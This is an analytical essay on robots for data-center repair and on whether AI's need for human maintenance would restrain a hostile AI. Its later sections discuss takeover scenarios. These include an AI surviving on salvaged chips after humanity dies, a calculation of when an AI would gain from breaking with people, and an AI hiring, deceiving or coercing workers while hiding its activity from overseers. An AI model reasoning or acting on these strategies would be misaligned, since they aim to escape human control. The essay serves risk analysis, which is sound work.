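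The Watney robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, so the newest AI hardware is the hardest for them to service.

Even Meta's older robots, which track inventory, have trouble with corners and with cables on the floor. Their cameras are black-and-white, so the robots can't tell a green status light from a red one. Workers complain about the time the robots spend charging, and tbreak reports that people have to open doors for them and guide them between buildings. A color camera and automatic doors would solve some of these problems cheaply, which suggests that Meta didn't design the robots or the buildings to work without people.

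One Meta worker told Wired that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs. This is one person's guess about a machine that doesn't yet work well enough. It covers only some jobs, but TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reported it as 80% of all the human roles. The article also quotes a Meta spokesperson, Francis Brennan, who pointed to a shortage of skilled workers and said "we need more workers, not fewer". Both claims could be true, because Meta is training electricians, mechanics and plumbers, while its robots mostly handle cables and servers.

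### Robots at other data centers

Some kinds of data-center robots are old and reliable. Tape libraries have used machines for decades to fetch backup tapes and load them into drives, as Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026) notes. Robotic patch panels, which several companies sell, move fiber connectors between ports inside a cabinet. Each robot handles one kind of object in a space built around it. Microsoft's *CRAFT* describes a newer example, a prototype library in which small robots carry glass plates that store data.

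Robots that move freely through a building mostly carry or inspect things. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* reports that in 2023 Meta showed motorized carts that move racks weighing up to 1,500 kilograms. Meta now uses them at several sites. Fortune (2026) reports strong demand from AI companies for four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, which patrol a site and send video and security alerts but don't repair anything.

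Startups are trying to build robots that can do technicians' repair work. The Swiss company Exclaim Robotics raised $4.95 million for robots that clean optics, reconnect cables and replace drives without changes to the building, according to Oladimeji (2026). Its chief executive, Helen Oleynikova, told Wired that the industry had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". She has a product to sell, but her criticism also covers her own company's robots. No operator is known to have handed even one common kind of server repair entirely to robots.

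### Results for general-purpose robots

General-purpose robots are improving, but their success still varies widely from task to task. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini Robotics 2, its first model to control a humanoid's whole body. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's success rates:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
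| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking something up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking something up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |

None of these tasks involved a server, where mistakes are more serious. A robot can put a watering can down slightly crooked without breaking anything, but pushing a transceiver in at the wrong angle can damage its socket.

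The robot was also far better at removing a bulb than at inserting one. In the tests by He and colleagues, reinserting the connector was harder than grasping it or pulling it out. A robot with this weakness would do more harm than good in maintenance, because it would disconnect parts that it couldn't reconnect.

### Which repairs robots could take over

The next table sorts technicians' work by how close robots are to doing it.

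| Task | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move racks, count stock, patrol | Done now | Robots do this at several sites, with some help from people |
| Press a power button | Done now | One fixed movement |
| Reseat parts, swap cables, clean fibers | Prototypes and supervised trials | Dense cabling, slow work |
| Replace drives, fans and power supplies | Plausible with redesigned racks | The parts slide out, but their shapes and latches vary |
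| Replace a whole compute tray | Plausible with redesigned racks | Heavy, with power, data and coolant connections |
| Replace a GPU board inside a tray | Unsolved | Many small steps, fragile contacts |
| Lay new fiber between racks | Unsolved | Long, flexible cables in crowded channels |
| Repair pumps, chillers and switchgear | Unsolved | Heavy, varied and dangerous work |

Cables are difficult for robots to handle because they bend in ways that software can't easily predict. In *CRAFT*, Chen, Chitambar and colleagues (2026) still describe routing a cable around obstacles as a challenge for robots. They built a gripper with rollers to keep the cable from jamming and tested it on a board of fixtures, which is much simpler than the channels above a row of racks.

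Redesigned racks would avoid some of this work. Hong and colleagues point out that large data centers use tens of transceiver designs. The electrical contacts follow a standard, but the end a person grips varies in shape, color and stiffness. Making the grips identical would help robots at little cost. ServerNews reports that SoftBank has proposed cable-free racks that machines could service, which would go further than Nvidia's cable-free Rubin trays.

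*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) takes this idea furthest, for data centers in space. Computers, drives and transceivers would come in cartridges, and a machine like a tape library would swap them. It would pull out the failed cartridge, store it separately, push in a new one while measuring the force, and check the electrical, optical and cooling connections before switching on the replacement. The machine would make only a few kinds of movement, so engineers could test it much more thoroughly than a general-purpose robot arm.

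However, replacing whole cartridges uses up spares faster. If 1% of 450,000 GPUs fail each year, the site needs 4,500 new GPUs a year. If the robot can only swap trays of four GPUs, and each failure hits a different tray, the site needs 4,500 trays a year, which hold 18,000 GPUs, or 4% of the fleet. Most of the GPUs in the discarded trays still work, but recovering them means taking the trays apart. A facility with no deliveries could get much the same benefit as swapping trays by installing the spares from the start and leaving failed trays in place. Robots would be more useful there for cleaning and reseating, which restore a link without using up a spare part.

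The designs also differ on whether to use humanoids. Hong and colleagues argue against them for most data-center tasks. Racks can hold 52 units of equipment, which makes them about 2.3 meters tall, and lifting heavy parts out of the top is difficult for anything with a human shape. Fingers are also too thick to fit between the cables. But a general-purpose robot would make more sense in a pump room or a switchgear hall, where there are many kinds of equipment, built for people with ordinary tools, and no single repair happens often enough to justify its own machine.

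None of the robot trials at Microsoft or Meta is known to include maintenance of power or cooling systems. Failures in those systems would likely shut down an unstaffed building before most of its GPUs failed, even if robots repaired the servers and cables.

### What a 96% success rate would mean

A site like Abilene, with 450,000 GPUs, would need roughly 4,500 to 13,500 physical repairs a year. Suppose robots succeeded at 96% of them, a higher rate than any of DeepMind's results above. They would fail at

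4,500 × 0.04 = 180 to 13,500 × 0.04 = 540 repairs a year,

or between one every two days and three every two days.

A second attempt would help if the first did no harm. If attempts were independent, the robot would fail twice in a row on only 0.16% of repairs, or 7 to 22 a year, but a bent pin or a hidden latch can make every attempt fail. The robot also has to detect when it has failed. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that monitors live video to detect failures during a task.

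A repair also has many steps. If replacing a tray takes ten steps and each succeeds 96% of the time, the whole repair succeeds

0.96^10 = 66%

of the time. To complete 96% of repairs, the robot would need to succeed at 99.6% of the individual steps. A high score on one simple movement therefore says little about a complete repair.

For a company with technicians, even 180 failed repairs a year might be acceptable if a person could finish the job. In a building with nobody inside, a 96% success rate for whole repairs would make an enormous difference. Suppose again that 1% of GPUs fail each year and each failure disables an eight-GPU server. Without repairs, 67% of the servers still run after five years. Now suppose a robot repairs 96% of failed servers, and in the other 4% of cases it leaves the server broken and also breaks a healthy one, which it then tries to repair. On average, each original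 failure permanently removes only

0.04 / 0.96 = 0.042 servers,

and 98% of the servers still run after five years, as long as there are enough spare parts.

The danger is that a robot's mistake could affect more than one server. A badly connected coolant hose could leak over a whole rack. If one repair in a thousand disabled a rack, the site would lose 5 to 14 racks a year. A mistake while working on switchgear could shut down an entire hall. Nobody has published how often repair robots cause accidents this large, and a test with 48 attempts is far too small to detect them.

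### Who repairs the robots

Robots have motors, gears, cables and batteries that wear out. Hong and colleagues want to avoid turning data-center technicians into robot technicians. They favor many small robots with common parts, which are cheaper to build and easier to repair than one large machine. For data centers in orbit, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* proposes adding visiting spacecraft, which could replace an entire local robot.

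Robots that repaired one another would need little time for it. As an illustration, suppose each robot works 16 hours a day, breaks down once every 500 working hours, and takes another robot ten hours to fix. The fleet then spends only 2% of its time on its own repairs. But each robot breaks down about 12 times a year. If the others can't fix one breakdown in ten, half of the fleet is gone after

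0.693 / (11.7 × 0.1) = 0.59 years, or 7 months.

If the robots can't fix one in a hundred of their own faults, half of the fleet lasts almost six years. How long the fleet lasts therefore depends much more on the rare faults that robots can't fix than on the time they spend fixing ordinary ones. The fleet would also need a stock of batteries, motors and grippers. The facility could keep extra robots switched off in storage, but their batteries would still age.

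A shared defect, such as a bad software update or a weak gear in every arm, could also stop the whole fleet at once, so a second type of robot would be a useful backup.

### Remote human operators

If people control the robots from another city, a facility can run with nobody inside. It still depends on those people, who can refuse to work, and on a network connection to them.

A cluster maintained by robots might not need many people. If robots handled 96% of repairs alone, a site like Abilene would have 180 to 540 repairs a year that needed an operator. At half an hour each, these would take 90 to 270 hours a year, or at most about a seventh of one full-time job. Covering every hour of the week would still take about five people, but they could serve many sites at once.

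Remote control also helps to separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its software. The people who trained the Analog Devices robot completed the task remotely with the same arm and gripper, so much of the robot's trouble with insertion must come from its software or sensors. A better AI system could take over such tasks without new hardware, but not repairs that no robot arm on site can do even under a skilled operator's control, such as lifting out a chiller's compressor.

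## Does the need for human maintenance limit what AI could do?

Today's clusters depend on people, whether those people work in the building, control robots from another city or make spare parts. Some writers on AI risk argue that this dependence would restrain even a hostile AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- AI runs on hardware that wears out.
- Only people can maintain and replace that hardware.
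- An AI with long-term goals needs the hardware to last.
- Such an AI therefore couldn't afford to destroy people or to defy them completely.

In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI), AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, responds to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts calls such an attack a form of potential murder-suicide, in which the AI would probably lose too because nobody would be left to run the power plants or make new GPUs.

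This supports only half of the conclusion. An AI that couldn't afford to kill everyone might still be able to control them.

### Worn-out and salvaged hardware

AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. If GPUs failed at a constant rate and lasted six years on average, about 15% would fail each year. Operators of recent GPUs have replaced only about 1% a year, although most of their records cover GPUs much less than six years old.

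Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that an AI could survive by starting very small. In an online debate, he imagined that all humans had died and left one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots salvage chips and solar cells to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes expects solar cells to last 30 years and thinks GPUs could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. He estimates that large data centers hold hundreds of millions of GPUs.

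With so many spares, ordinary failures would hardly matter. Suppose the AI keeps 1,000 GPUs running and has 100,000 in storage. At a failure rate of 1% a year, it uses ten spares annually. Even at 23%, Titan's peak rate, it uses 230, and the spares last

100,000 / 230 = 435 years.

The stored chips would probably have corroded or aged in other ways long before then. But without people, wear would clearly limit how much computing an AI could do far more than its ability to survive.

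Electricity is a more urgent problem. The person debating Byrnes first said the grid would collapse within days, but then accepted that an AI with its own solar panels could slowly rebuild industry. Today's large models run on about eight GPUs. A 10-kilowatt server would need about 125 panels rated at 400 watts each, if they averaged a fifth of their rated output, and roughly the batteries of two electric cars to run overnight. A capable robot could probably find and connect all of this equipment in one suburb.

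The robots are the weakest part of the scenario. Suppose each of the two robots breaks down about 12 times a year, a repair takes ten hours, and the other robot can't fix one breakdown in ten. On average, the pair would last only four or five months before one was beyond repair or both were broken at once. Byrnes's AI would need robots that could fix nearly every fault in each other, or that could build new robots faster than existing ones failed.

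### Spare parts and chip factories

Salvage postpones the need for new hardware but doesn't end it. Technicians can't replace a part that nobody makes, as Titan's operators found when they needed thousands of GPUs of a model Nvidia had discontinued. A cluster therefore depends not only on technicians but also on the companies that make its parts, and ultimately on chip factories.

Those factories rely on suppliers around the world. The Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes how the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC uses diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and machines from a single Dutch company to print circuits on silicon. Globaia's *AI Chain*, an online map of AI's physical supply chain, shows 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, one company, country or site controls most of the world's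 supply. In *The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, dnhkng argues that even a superintelligence would need this whole network to get advanced chips, and would therefore need a working economy and human cooperation.

Much of this knowledge isn't written down. AI Impacts notes that engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and that other organizations have struggled to copy it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar point in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. If every semiconductor worker vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

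Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip production is a bottleneck for them. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* adds that an AI able to do all remote mental work would already have most of the skills needed to operate machines. It compares such an AI to a person who becomes passable at new controls within hours and proficient within months. That comparison fits driving an excavator better than running a chip factory, where a small mistake can ruin weeks of production.

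Byrnes thinks an AI could also make chips with electron-beam machines, which draw circuits directly onto silicon. They are much easier to build than the Dutch lithography machines but so slow that, by his estimate, a factory would need millions of them. No company would pay for that, but an AI without competitors might still do it. It would still need a large industry able to build millions of precision machines.

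Losing access to chip factories would take years to affect an AI, because its existing chips would keep working. Its dependence on those factories can also shrink gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a machine-run industry in space that might at first import precision parts, tools and spares from Earth, then make more and more of them itself. An AI on Earth could stop cooperating with people before it had a chip factory, if it expected to have one before its working chips ran out.

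AI Impacts considers this a reckless gamble unless the AI has tested every step. People would notice such tests, because it is easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors or running its own power grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also predicts that the necessary infrastructure would be hard to hide, since it would have to grow to about the size of the world economy.

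People would probably detect an industry that an AI built in secret, but the AI wouldn't have to hide anything if companies built the infrastructure for profit. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate their own work. Each new automated factory would look like ordinary progress, which people might welcome, and it would also test whether AI could do the job.

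### Whether the AI needs to last

An AI that cares about the distant future has a strong reason to keep its hardware running. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might have no such goals, but argues that it would then have less reason to seize resources or kill people. This makes a deliberate attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some people commit murder-suicide, and an AI could follow the orders of a person who didn't care whether the AI survived. An AI could also be capable enough to cause a disaster but not to realize that the disaster would cut off its own electricity.

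Even an AI that wants to last might not wait until it can do without people, because they might shut it down first. Let s be its chance of surviving if it breaks with people now, and d the chance that they shut it down if it waits. If it cares only about survival, breaking with people now is better when

s > 1 − d.

The need for human maintenance keeps an AI's chance of surviving without people low. If that chance were 30%, the AI would wait before trying to do without people unless it thought they were more than 70% likely to shut it down. Better robots would raise its chance of survival in the future, which gives it a further reason to wait, but they would also make the need for human maintenance less of a restraint.

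RAND, a US research organization, also treated maintenance as a requirement in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and extreme global warming. The Sociable lists four things that an AI would need in order to cause human extinction in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing extinction
- the ability to connect with key cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment
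- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, so the AI would have to keep acting without human maintainers after society had begun to collapse.

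To meet RAND's condition, the AI would need its machines to run only until it had achieved its goal. Some computing hardware could run for years without repairs if it had power. An AI that didn't care what happened afterwards might therefore never need a chip factory, though it would need robots or other equipment that could act outside the data center.

### Self-sufficient AI

An AI that wanted to outlast humanity would have to do much more. In January 2026 Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone. It means a population of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, which together could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair their power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and find new materials when the old ones ran short.

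Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI depends on what AI systems actually run, not just on what they could do. If AI could operate every power plant but people still ran them, the AI population might not survive the sudden loss of those people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee disagrees with almost every step of her argument.

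| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI be self-sufficient? | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than 10% chance within 20 years, median 50, 10 to 20% chance of never |
| What holds humanoid robots back? | Mostly their software | Also their hands, energy use, durability and repair costs |
| Can AI learn unwritten skills? | Yes, through training or trial and error | Perhaps, but it could take decades |
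| Who does the last 1% of a job? | General-purpose robots | People, probably for a long time |

Lee bases much of his forecast on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's sidewalk delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown, but its robots are still not everywhere. Self-driving cars handled 99% of situations long before they were reliable enough to carry passengers without a human driver. Lee expects that once somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, it will take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

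Cotra replies that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If production doubled every year from 10,000, the total after n years would be

10,000 × (2^n − 1).

If production doubled every year, the total would be about 5 million robots after nine years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. If production tripled every year, the total would be almost 100 million after nine years. Cotra's forecast is therefore compatible with annual doubling if a few million robots are enough, as she suggests, but not if AI needs the 100 million that Lee has in mind. If robots wore out quickly, the number in service would be smaller than these totals.

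Current robot trials partly support each view. People could do the Analog Devices task by remote control, which fits Cotra's view that software is the main problem. But data centers still rely on people for server repairs, and Starship's experience shows that a robot can work well for years without coming into wide use.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. This supports the idea that an AI economy could expand very quickly, but the calculation assumes full automation, so it doesn't show when people would stop being necessary.

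Cotra also thinks a superintelligent AI might avoid the need for humanoid robots by directing laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks such machines could take decades to develop. Data on GPU failures and robot repairs can't help settle this disagreement, because the machines wouldn't use today's chips or factories.

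### How many people AI needs

Long before AI becomes self-sufficient, it may need far fewer people than it does now. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, but neither offered a calculation. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole production chain, count the people at each stage and track how the number changes. Globaia's map could be a starting point, since it shows the stages and the links between them.

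The number of people an AI would need depends on how long it has to keep running. A few dozen technicians could handle the server repairs at a site the size of Abilene until their spare parts ran out. Running the site for several years would also require cooling and power specialists, grid crews and fuel suppliers. Replacing its GPUs would require chip factories, as well as the mines, ports and machine makers that account for much of Cotra's estimate.

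Automation would have to be nearly complete to reduce the number of people AI needs to thousands. If AI needs 50 million people today and robots took over 99% of their work, the rest would still take half a million people. Reaching 5,000 would require automating 99.99% of it. Lee argues that even this is optimistic because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be at that mine. He expects AI to need far more than thousands of people, perhaps tens of millions, until robots can do nearly everything.

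People may also become easier to replace while AI still needs many of them. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human workers before it runs fully automated factories, because directing people requires only better software. Cotra imagines unskilled workers who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace its workers, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. An AI that needed a million such workers might depend less on each one than AI now depends on one experienced chip engineer.

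Cotra cares how many people an AI would need because the number affects how it might take over. An AI that needs tens of millions of people has to keep most of the world economy working, but if it needs only hundreds or thousands, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

### From needing people to obeying them

The idea that AI couldn't defy people depends on three claims: AI needs people's work, people can withhold that work, and withholding it would stop the AI soon enough to matter. Evidence about broken GPUs and pumps supports only the first.

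A technician could keep an AI running without supporting its goals or even knowing about them. If a hostile AI controlled the software that opens repair tickets, its tickets would look like any others. The companies that make filters, fuel and transceivers would know even less about where their products ended up.

An AI could also pay people directly. On RentAHuman, a website that two software engineers launched in February 2026, AI agents hire people for physical tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job ads and describes an agent that paid someone to deliver beer to a convention after noticing that supplies were low. There is less work than the number of ads suggests. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*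 (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing. An AI that needed data-center repairs would probably do better to hire an ordinary maintenance company by email.

Threats could also work. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquerors usually take control without killing most of the population. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, before the country surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to remove its need for people. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, whereas an AI without robots would need people to carry out its threats, and they could refuse. Still, Cotra also considers it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep control while it depended on people for important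 physical work.

AI Impacts replies that an AI would have to win over all the people with the relevant skills, who live in many countries and hold different beliefs. Persuading each of them to help it against humanity would be hard, but getting them to keep doing their normal jobs for their normal pay would be much easier.

To use their power, workers would have to recognize the danger and stop work together. Oracle forecasts 1,000 workers at Abilene. If 950 of them walked out, the remaining 50 could still do the server repairs, provided they had the right skills. A strike by a few specialists who are hard to replace could do more damage than a walkout by hundreds of others.

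How quickly a strike would affect an AI also varies greatly between jobs. Without technicians, a facility with power might keep half of its serving capacity for anywhere from three months to three years. Chip workers could strike for years before existing GPUs ran out. Grid and fuel workers could stop most sites within days, once the backup diesel was gone. An AI with copies in several countries could survive even such a shutdown, unless workers in all those countries acted at about the same time.

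People who rely on AI may also hesitate to cut it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists this dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. Shutting down a data center that also helps run hospitals, banks and the power grid would hurt the people who shut it down.

This reliance could grow over time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models it as natural selection between people who can live without AI and people who can't. Independence costs a fraction c of a person's offspring in every normal generation. With probability p in each generation, AI fails and only the independent people have children. If a share x of the population is independent, these assumptions give a long-run growth rate of

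(1 − p) × ln(1 − cx) + p × ln(x(1 − c)),

which is highest at x = p/c, as long as p is smaller than c. If independence costs 20% and AI fails in 1% of generations, the best share is only 5%. The more reliable AI becomes, the fewer people keep the skills they would need to restrict it. The model covers many generations and leaves out laws and deliberate choices, such as paying some workers to practice running a power grid by hand.

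### Institutions that need people

Something similar may apply to whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. Citizens have direct influence through voting and consumer choice, but they also have influence because governments need their taxes, companies need their labor, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. If AI took over this work, institutions could lose much of their reason to look after people, even if no AI tried to seize power.

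In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes a stronger version that he calls the "thin veneer" view. On this view, democracy and welfare exist only because people could otherwise strike or stop consuming.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that people lose their influence whenever a government stops needing their taxes. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even the most oil-rich governments still need people to staff their offices and armies, so there is not yet an example of a government that needs almost nobody.

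The need for maintenance would preserve only a small part of the influence people have through their work. Suppose AI replaced most office workers but data centers still needed technicians. A government that taxed AI companies would need little from most of its citizens. Only a small group of technicians, electricians and chip engineers could withhold work that AI depended on, and they might use that power to negotiate higher pay for themselves. That would give their employers another reason to replace them with robots.
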